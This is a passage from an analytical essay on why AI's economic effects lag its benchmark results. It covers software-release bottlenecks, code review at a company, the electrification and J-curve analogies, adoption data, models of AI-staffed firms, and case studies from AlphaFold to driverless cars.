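Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that agents working alone cannot release software, so the release figure excludes them. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

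Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the decline along the chain to human work at the later stages. Their model treats each stage as a constant-elasticity combination of the previous stage's output and new effort, and an elasticity of 0.25 fits the data. With that elasticity and a weight of one half on the previous stage, an unlimited supply from that stage raises the next stage's output by only 26%. A tool that helps a little with the last stage can therefore raise final output more than one that helps a lot with the first.

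The estimate of 0.25 assumes that the 17.3-fold increase in lines of code is all extra work. If AI writes longer code for the same feature, part of the decline comes from counting lines, and the true elasticity could be higher. The study also covers mainly public projects and leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

Users may be a further bottleneck, since producing apps faster will not help if people have no time for more of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover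 them, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

A company can respond to a bottleneck in ways that individual developers can't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests that passed review and entered the code. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

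AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and the rest of the gain grew with use. Two other methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. They also call the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, output rose by a statistically insignificant 12% in code projects begun before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones.

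The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company let AI reviewers take over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The bottleneck in code review eased, and output continued to rise. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure doesn't capture code that works today and will be hard to maintain in three years. The number of pull requests doesn't show whether the company found a more efficient way to review code or gave up quality it will need later.

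### Ways around a slow task

Those who expect faster growth argue that AI will remove the bottlenecks one after another. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than he assumes. The post quotes 13% for his fastest scenario, while the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper gives nearly 10%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses a forecast from an earlier version of the paper, in which output is 4% higher by 2040. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and its dates are only approximate.

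This disagreement is mostly about how soon machines will do the remaining tasks, since growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model also explodes once no weak links are left. The company studied by He and colleagues shows that a bottleneck can ease within months when AI can already do a version of the slow task. But reviewing code is similar to writing it, so the case provides little evidence about tasks that need a body, a licence or a client's trust.

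People can also move to the slow task, which increases the gain. In the example with two equal tasks and an elasticity of 1/2, output doubles if the worker does the same amount of the second task as before, and quadruples if the worker spends the whole day on it. For the economy, at an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by about 19% if the displaced workers do nothing. If there were as many displaced workers as remaining ones, and they joined them and did equally good work, GDP would rise by about 48%, even without new machines. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise as people learned their new jobs.

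The estimate of 0.25 for software doesn't show how much such movement helps, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang's model holds effort at the later stages fixed. If developers put the time they saved into testing and releasing, the 30% already includes the benefit.

Finally, firms can redesign production around the fast step. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller, move people to merging and releasing software, and use AI to shorten approvals. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a more extreme case, the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid people to review code. Critics have questioned the quality of code made this way, and some developers insist that a human must approve every change.

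Redesigning work can raise output more than improving the AI. If AI cuts the time needed for 30% of the work to zero, output rises to 1.43 times its old level, and further progress on that 30% cannot raise it more. If the firm then eliminates half of the remaining work, output reaches 2.86 times its old level with the same AI. Jones and Tonetti's model largely excludes such redesign because it assumes a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. In Imas, Koh and Legg's model of firms, by contrast, better coordination changes how large a firm should be. Scores on the fast task will not show when firms will reorganise, so forecasting the timing requires studying how they do it.

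## Adoption, reorganisation and the economic record so far

A firm that buys an AI tool usually gains a little at once, and more later if it reorganises its work around the tool. Reorganising costs money and can take years, and the cost tends to appear in national statistics before the benefit. Small effects today could therefore be followed by either large or small effects later.

### The electric motor

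Economists who expect AI's economic benefits to arrive late often compare it with the electric motor. David (1990) made the comparison famous when he used it to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. He dates the start of electrification to Edison's light bulb in 1879 and the first central power stations in 1881. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light.

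David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what followed.

| Period | Electric share of factory power at the end | Growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Three decades to 1919 | Just over 50% | Under 1% a year |
| 1919 to 1929 | Nearly 80% | Over 5% a year |

By 1919, electricity supplied half of the power in American factories, but productivity had barely changed in a generation. Most of the productivity gain came as electricity's share rose from half to four fifths. That share was therefore a poor guide to electricity's effect on output.

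Electricity brought factories little benefit at first because owners used it to turn the machinery they already had. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Early motors turned sections of the same shafts, an arrangement called group drive. Under unit drive, which spread in the 1920s, each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the rest. But few would scrap a working factory to get these benefits, so most waited until they had reason to build a new one.

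Other events gave them that reason. The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Investment in new plant was also high. David and Wright attribute the boom to both electricity and the new labour market. Even with a perfect understanding of motors, a forecaster in 1900 could not have predicted when the boom would happen without foreseeing a world war and a change in immigration law.

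The evidence that electricity caused the boom comes mostly from comparisons between industries. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and industries that electrified more got more output from their capital. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that few data on individual factories survive because census records were destroyed, so it is hard to separate the effect of electric motors from that of higher wages or assembly lines.

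Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across most of the economy but needs complementary changes before it yields large benefits. The definition David and Wright quote also requires wide scope for improvement. They worry that economists apply the term too freely, to technologies ranging from waterwheels to lasers. Economists also identify general-purpose technologies after the fact, from those that succeeded. The history of electricity shows how long a large effect can take to arrive, but it cannot show that AI will have one.

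### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why measured productivity can dip before it rises. Firms adopting a general-purpose technology must also retrain staff, redesign processes and develop new products. This work creates something of lasting value, but national accounts mostly leave it out, counting the workers' hours as an input and recording no matching output.

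Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a month. It buys an AI system and sets ten of them to rewriting procedures and training colleagues. Output drops to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten have built something useful. When they return to production, the new procedures let everyone make 1.2 units, so output reaches 120 and measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. This rise overstates the technical improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the ten workers' earlier effort.

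For the whole economy, the error in measured growth of total factor productivity is

**(hidden capital's share of output × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)**

Early on, the second term, hidden investment, is larger. If hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 40% a year, while the hidden capital earns 1% of output and grows by 30%, official figures understate growth by half a percentage point a year. If investment later levels off while the capital earns 4% of output and grows by 5% a year, the figures overstate growth by 0.2 points. The error disappears once both stop growing.

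Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden part. If investors value a company far above the cost of its buildings and equipment, the difference may reflect hidden assets. Earlier research had found that a dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of market value. In the 2021 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity in 2017 was 15.9% above the official level when hidden assets tied to computers and software are included.

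This correction does not explain the disappointing growth that followed the computer boom. In the 2018 version, official productivity growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell further, from 2.53% to 0.85%, because counting hidden investment added more to growth in the boom than in the slump. The result shows that a J-curve can exist without explaining a period of weak growth, though it assumes that each dollar of visible investment always brings the same amount of hidden investment.

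The size of any J-curve for AI is very uncertain. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, puts business spending on generative AI at $30 to 40 billion in 2025. If all of it were American and each dollar came with nine dollars of hidden investment, the hidden investment would be about 1% of US GDP. If each dollar came with only one, it would be about 0.1%. Share prices may not narrow the range much, because either hidden investment or a speculative boom could raise them. Messer expects the payoff to take five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers, but his article is an opinion piece, and he has an interest in the answer because he founded an AI company.

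### Institutions and artificial workers

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a slow transition. They expect transformative effects to take decades. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages: better models, products built on them, users learning to use the products, and changes to organisations and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of these limits. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

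In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because their argument concerns what happens after a model is released. They say that users' habits change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much more uncertain. If they are right, institutions both delay AI's impact and make its timing harder to predict. This is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of decades, which is a forecast of the stage that is hardest to predict.

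The opposing case is that, unlike a motor, an AI system able to do a whole job could read the same emails and follow the same instructions as a new employee, so a firm would have to change little more than it does when it hires someone. AI could also spread without existing firms changing at all, if new firms staffed by AI took their customers. Imas and colleagues argue that such firms might work well because copies of one model can share all their information about a task, whereas people hand over summaries, and because the copies have no careers to protect.

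Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. A firm run by AI would still need a licence to practise medicine, and its customers would still want someone they could hold legally responsible. This argument is strong for hospitals and air traffic control but weaker for software or design, where anyone may set up a business and sell online. The speed of AI's impact may therefore differ greatly between industries, even if they all have access to the same model.

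### How quickly people and firms have taken up AI

Many people have tried AI, but it accounts for few of their working hours. A February 2026 article in Mint collects the American figures. A tracker by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. About 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of all working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

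Both sides can cite that last pair of numbers. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each year, AI will be involved in half of all working hours in about 21 years, close to the two decades that electric motors took to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in about five years. Two measurements are too few to distinguish linear from exponential growth, and both were taken before the agents that could act most like workers came into wide use.

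*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies seem to be adopting agents faster than they can profit from them, as one would expect if the gains follow a J-curve or if the technology's benefits are modest.

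Users can be slow to adopt better models even when switching costs nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone used them. Use rose dramatically, almost overnight, when OpenAI changed the product so that GPT-5 chose the right model automatically. OpenAI also sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their business. Current systems evidently still need more help to fit into a business than a capable new employee would, so the case for artificial workers remains a claim about future systems.

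A field experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies tested whether access to AI reorganises work by itself. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* reports that active users of the AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no clear sign that this time went into other tasks or that the pattern of work changed. The trial lasted six months and tested an assistant, which is more like attaching an electric motor to a factory's existing drive shaft than redesigning the factory.

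### When AI systems work in teams

Most benchmarks test one system at a time, but production happens in organisations. Imas and colleagues, all three affiliated with Google DeepMind, model firms in which two kinds of ability matter. Competence, or skill at the tasks themselves, raises output by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination, the ability to work with others, determines how large a firm can usefully grow. The model uses invented numbers, and its results are not forecasts.

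Their example has coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A product needs both skills, so the model treats them as weak links and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean:

**competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)**

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. In a team with equal numbers of each, the average score is 5 for both skills, so the team's competence is 2/(1/5 + 1/5), or 5. It is nearly three times as competent as any of its members, although no one's skills have improved.

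Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, *m*, and on their average coordination, *c*:

**output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)**

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of coordination, which keeps rising as long as *c* is below 1. With *c* at 0.75, the best size is six.

| Firm | Competence | Output per worker |
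|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 13.8 |

An AI system that scored 3 at both tasks would beat every coder and writer working alone. But a firm made up of its copies would score 3, while a balanced human team of the same size and with the same coordination would score 5. A benchmark comparing the system with individuals would therefore wrongly suggest that it was ready to replace them.

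Tests of individuals also undervalue people who are good at working with others. A third type in the example, the coordinator, scores only 1 at both tasks but has a *c* of 0.97. A coordinator working alone makes a little over 2 units, but adding one to a balanced team of six raises the firm's output by about 8, mostly by making the others more productive.

Change can be gradual or abrupt, depending on whether AI joins human firms or competes with them. Suppose people and AI copies cost the same. In one version of the example, AI works inside a mixed firm, which gradually replaces its specialists as the AI slowly improves at both tasks. In another, the AI's task scores stay at 4 and only its coordination improves, which a test of a single copy would not detect. When *c* is 0.84, a firm of AI copies makes about 13.4 units per copy, less than the 13.8 per person in the best human teams. At 0.86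 it makes about 14.1, so human-only firms can no longer compete and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

A second break comes when *c* passes 1 and firms no longer have a best size. In a large enough market, almost all production then moves to a single AI firm. Human firms can survive in small markets, where a giant AI firm would have too few customers. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition and limited computing capacity to prevent such an extreme outcome in practice.

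Today's AI systems appear well short of that point. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Toby Ord that doubling the number of agents on a task raises output by roughly 39 to 60%, whereas at the threshold output would also double. That estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner. Other studies found that teams of agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because information got lost between them. An OpenAI researcher has said that agents trained together tend to end up working separately. Even in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, people did much of the coordinating.

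The threshold may also not exist. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that AI cannot reduce the time a manager spends on each worker below a certain floor, because some decisions are hard to reverse and need a person's judgement. A manager who spends an eighth of their time on each worker can supervise eight people. If AI removes all the routine work but each worker still takes 2% of the manager's time, the limit is fifty, however good the AI becomes. Without a floor, there would be no limit on how many people a manager could supervise. Farach, who works at Microsoft, has not measured the floor and says its size in real firms is unknown. His model is about human managers, so it does not rule out a threshold for firms made up entirely of AI.

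The choice between the two models matters a great deal for forecasting. With a floor, firms become flatter and then stabilise, so past trends are a reasonable guide. With a threshold, firms could change little for decades and then change suddenly. Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows as more copies of a model work together, each with a fixed amount of computing power, which would give some warning of such a change.

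### Productivity and jobs to late 2026

Mint's article gives several reasons to doubt that US productivity surged in 2025, when output grew by 2.2% and employment by only 0.1%. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. An estimate based on hours worked puts productivity growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary work also removed many workers from less productive jobs, which raises average output per worker without making anyone more productive.

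Much of the growth also came from building data centres. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment made up about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though his figure does not subtract imported chips. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity growth was close to zero once they excluded the effect of such investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses it well, so this growth reflects what companies spend on AI and is weak evidence of what AI does for its users.

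The share of working hours that involved AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025. A review of workplace studies found average productivity gains of 15 to 30% when people use AI. Multiplying the two gives an overall productivity gain of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. Mint calls this estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, assumed that AI is used in 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours and got a total gain of 0.125 to 0.875 points.

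Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 executives for a study published in 2026. According to Mint, the executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Managers would find it very hard to notice a firm-wide gain of half a percent, so the survey rules out large effects but not small ones.

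Young workers are the main exception to these muted effects. Studies collected by Imas and colleagues find that junior employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7 to 19%, mainly because firms are hiring fewer people, and that starting pay has dropped by 4.2%. Senior workers' employment and pay have held steady or risen. The 19% figure comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's study of workers aged 22 to 25, which they updated in August 2026. They found no widespread displacement among other workers. The pattern fits the model of firms, in which machines compete first with people who have ordinary task skills and little experience of running a team.

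It also fits other explanations. American employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month in 2025, and when hiring slows, people looking for their first job suffer most. Comparing them with workers in less exposed occupations removes some of this effect, but not if exposed occupations such as programming had a separate slump. Even a real effect on young workers would be weak evidence about output, since a firm can stop hiring juniors either because AI already does their work or because it expects AI to do so soon.

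New firms may offer a better early sign, because they have nothing to reorganise. Start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar firms founded at the same time, and a smaller share of their staff are managers or entry-level workers. Headcounts alone do not show whether these start-ups produce as much as their rivals. If they do, they are already working in a way that older firms may take years to copy.

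### Late, small or hidden

AI's real effect could be larger than the official figures show. Uncounted investment would lower measured productivity, as in the J-curve, and the statistics also miss some free services and improvements in quality. If productivity growth normally varies by about a percentage point from year to year, even a fully counted boost of 0.3 points would take many years to detect.

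Firms have trouble measuring knowledge work too. The Decoder cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives judged productivity by activity, such as the number of emails sent. These measures could overstate AI's benefit, because AI can double the number of drafts without improving any decisions. They would also miss the improvement when a lawyer uses the time saved to give better advice.

None of this shows that a large effect is coming. Calling the missing effect a lag assumes that it will arrive, and the J-curve makes that assumption easy to defend, because poor figures now can always be counted as investment in better ones later. The evidence so far should lower people's estimates more if they expected a short lag. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of having a large effect, equally likely to arrive at any time within 20 years. After four years without it, that chance should fall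 to about 44%. If the period were five years instead, it should fall to about 17%.

The starting date matters as much as the length of the lag. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People who expect AI to act as a worker would instead count from the capable agents of 2026, so by their count almost no time has passed. That is a fair reply if they say in advance which system they are counting from and when they would give up waiting.

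A lag should also be detectable before it ends. In the 1920s, the industries that electrified most made the best use of their capital, and a similar pattern today would appear first among firms that have reorganised around AI. If productivity grows faster at those firms than at competitors that bought the same tools without reorganising, the case for a lag becomes much stronger, even while national productivity stays flat. To test this, researchers need to follow the same firms for several years and record what they spend on AI, how they change their work and how much they produce.

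## Six narrow achievements that spread or stalled

The AI agents of 2026 are too new to show how long a test result takes to lead to a broad effect. Several older AI systems passed a famous test years ago, and their later history is on record.

| Case | Milestone | Routine use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures (AlphaFold) | November 2020: near-experimental accuracy in a blind contest | July 2021: free database | 8 months |
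| Weather forecasting | Late 2022: better skill scores than the leading physics-based model | February 2025: daily forecasts at the European centre | Just over 2 years |
| New materials (GNoME) | November 2023: 2.2 million predicted crystals | None on a large scale | None yet |
| Radiology | 2017: a model beats specialists at spotting pneumonia | 2024: about half of radiologists use some AI, nearly always as an aid | About 7 years |
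| Driverless cars | October 2005: 132 miles across a desert | October 2020: public taxi service near Phoenix | 15 years |
| IBM's Watson | February 2011: victory in a television quiz | None that lasted in cancer care | Never |

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions, and the assessors treat a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

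Winning teams rarely averaged above 40 until 2016, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. One assessor predicted that AlphaFold2 would change medicine, research and "everything". DeepMind published 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

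Biologists still solve protein structures in the laboratory at the same rate as before AlphaFold, although many people expected its predictions to replace experiments. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a researcher may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached. The predictions also contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 structures in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position.

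Biologists use AlphaFold to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, they reconstruct a protein's shape from the pattern of X-rays it scatters, which is much quicker if they can start from a similar shape, such as an AlphaFold prediction. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no known relative than for other proteins. By early 2024, the difference was under 10 points.

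To measure the effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had an experimental structure before 2021, for which a prediction added little, with those that had none, for which it added a great deal. After the release, the number of papers about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. Some of this increase may come from biologists switching from one protein to another. The unsolved proteins also started from a low base, since each solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers. Even if none of the new work displaced other research, these figures imply only about 6 to 14% more papers on proteins overall.

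Drug development shows no effect yet. Hill and Stein looked for an increase in early experiments that test whether candidate drugs bind to proteins with newly revealed structures, and found none in three years. The estimate is imprecise, and the data omit much of drug companies' private work. Their favoured explanation, which they call speculative, is that researchers must first establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease. John Jumper, one of AlphaFold's creators, similarly notes in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that structure prediction is only one component of drug discovery. Since a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, drugs that began with the 2021 database would not be due for approval until the 2030s.

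Other figures make the effect look larger. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) links 550,000 publications to AlphaFold2, directly or indirectly, and estimates that 218,000 used it in their methods. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights a finding from the same analysis that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. These researchers may have switched from familiar proteins to novel ones without submitting more structures overall. A study that Hill and Stein cite also found that productive laboratories were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so the tool may not have caused all of the 40% difference.

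### Weather forecasts

A conventional forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern how it changes. A machine-learned model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another. In late 2022 Google DeepMind released results for one such model, GraphCast, which beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

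ECMWF put its own machine-learned model, AIFS, into daily operation on 25 February 2025. It reports that AIFS beats physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and uses about a thousandth of the energy for each forecast (ECMWF, 2025). In July ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, so users can see the range of likely weather. According to an assessment in ECMWF's newsletter, machine-learned forecasts also change less erratically from one run to the next.

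AIFS accurately forecast the snow that fell on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025, an event expected about once in a hundred years. ECMWF cites this forecast in response to sceptics who doubted that a model trained on the past could predict events with no precedent in its data, but it is a single example that ECMWF chose. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that rainfall forecasts, which had been a weakness, improved substantially once the developers forced the model to respect certain physical limits.

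AIFS spread quickly partly because nobody had to give anything up to use it. ECMWF still runs its physics-based model alongside AIFS, and it needs to, because AIFS takes its starting conditions from that system and was trained on historical records made with an earlier version of it. National weather services receive the new forecasts through the same channels as the old ones. If AIFS gets worse, they will know within days, because they can compare every forecast with the weather that followed. None of these figures measures what the improvement is worth to farmers or airlines, so the economic effect of this rapid adoption is unknown.

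### New materials

GNoME, also from Google DeepMind, predicts stable crystals. A neural network filters a huge number of candidate compounds, and a quantum-mechanical calculation then checks those that pass. A crystal counts as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. Aykol (2024), presenting the work for DeepMind, claimed 2.2 million new structures, more than 400,000 of them stable. The original article in *Nature* called this a tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

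Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), both experimental chemists, checked the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. They chose ten of the 384,870 stable entries at random and found a known structure that corresponded to each. In most cases, the predicted crystal was a known one with two nearly identical metals placed in separate positions. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where such an arrangement can be stable. In a furnace, the atoms would almost certainly mix at random, and the supposedly new crystal would be a variant of an old one.

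Other entries could never become practical materials. More than 41,000 of them, about 11%, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram.

The random check covered only ten entries, so it can't rule out tens of thousands of truly new structures. If a quarter of the database had no known counterpart, ten random picks would include none of those entries about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves call it impressive that the method found a new composition in one complicated family of alloys. DeepMind also reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which supports the calculations but covers only 0.2% of the list.

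To find out which of the others are real, researchers have to make them one at a time. Even then, a crystal becomes a material only when it proves useful for something. Cheetham and Seshadri argue from the history of superconductors and lithium-ion batteries that most breakthroughs came from exploring compounds chemists already knew, which would mean that a shortage of candidates was not what held the field back.

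### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in late 2026.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown about 10% since that claim. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 open positions in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations.

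Hinton has since said he was speaking only about the analysis of images. On that reading he was partly right. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models can be used for only one question about one kind of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers did not use. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, points out that somebody still has to know which model to use.

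In 1998 American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and the government later paid doctors $7 extra per scan for using it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of mammograms, at least partly because of the fee. Yet a study of 430,000 scans taken between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers.

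Newer tools can have a similar problem. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford explains that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to track down every finding and decide whether it is real.

Reading scans is also only part of the job. Radiologists spent 36% of their time on it in a 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, though the share is probably higher for those who now work remotely. By the speed-up limit, AI that read every scan instantly would let the radiologists in the study handle at most 56% more patients. Demand can grow enough to absorb that gain. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made each scan faster to read, the number of scans per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

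Rules on payment and liability also limit how far software can replace doctors. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Mousa says malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, is an exception. It may work without a doctor, but only on sharp photographs of adults with no previous diagnosis, and its maker compensates clinics for the software's mistakes.

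Developers have still concentrated on radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,094 radiology products among 1,430 American authorisations. The lead author, a radiologist who founded GigHz, suggests that digital images and common file formats gave developers "somewhere to put AI". Authorisation permits a product's use but does not show that anyone uses it.

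The best evidence of a benefit comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography with or without AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. According to HealthDay (2026), cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. Screening had missed some of these cancers. These results were enough to conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse.

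Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI allowed one of them to skip most of the scans. In American hospitals, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram alone, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The same software can therefore be worth far more in one country than in another, a difference that accuracy scores don't measure.

### Driverless cars

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without a crew by 2015. To speed this up, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, organised a desert race for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant travelled about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

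Google started its own project in 2009, led by Sebastian Thrun, who had headed Stanford's team. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin promised that ordinary people would be able to ride in such cars within five years. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after his promise. The military goal for 2015 was not met.

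By February 2026, Waymo was reporting more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is a real business, but still a tiny share of all driving. Through September 2025, its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in one year.

The race left out most of what makes driving hard. It had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and each team received the route in advance. Much of the later work went into rare situations, such as a cyclist falling or a police officer waving cars through a red light.

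Safety was also slow to prove. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates after fewer miles. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that the company's cars had about 80% fewer crashes causing injury in 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

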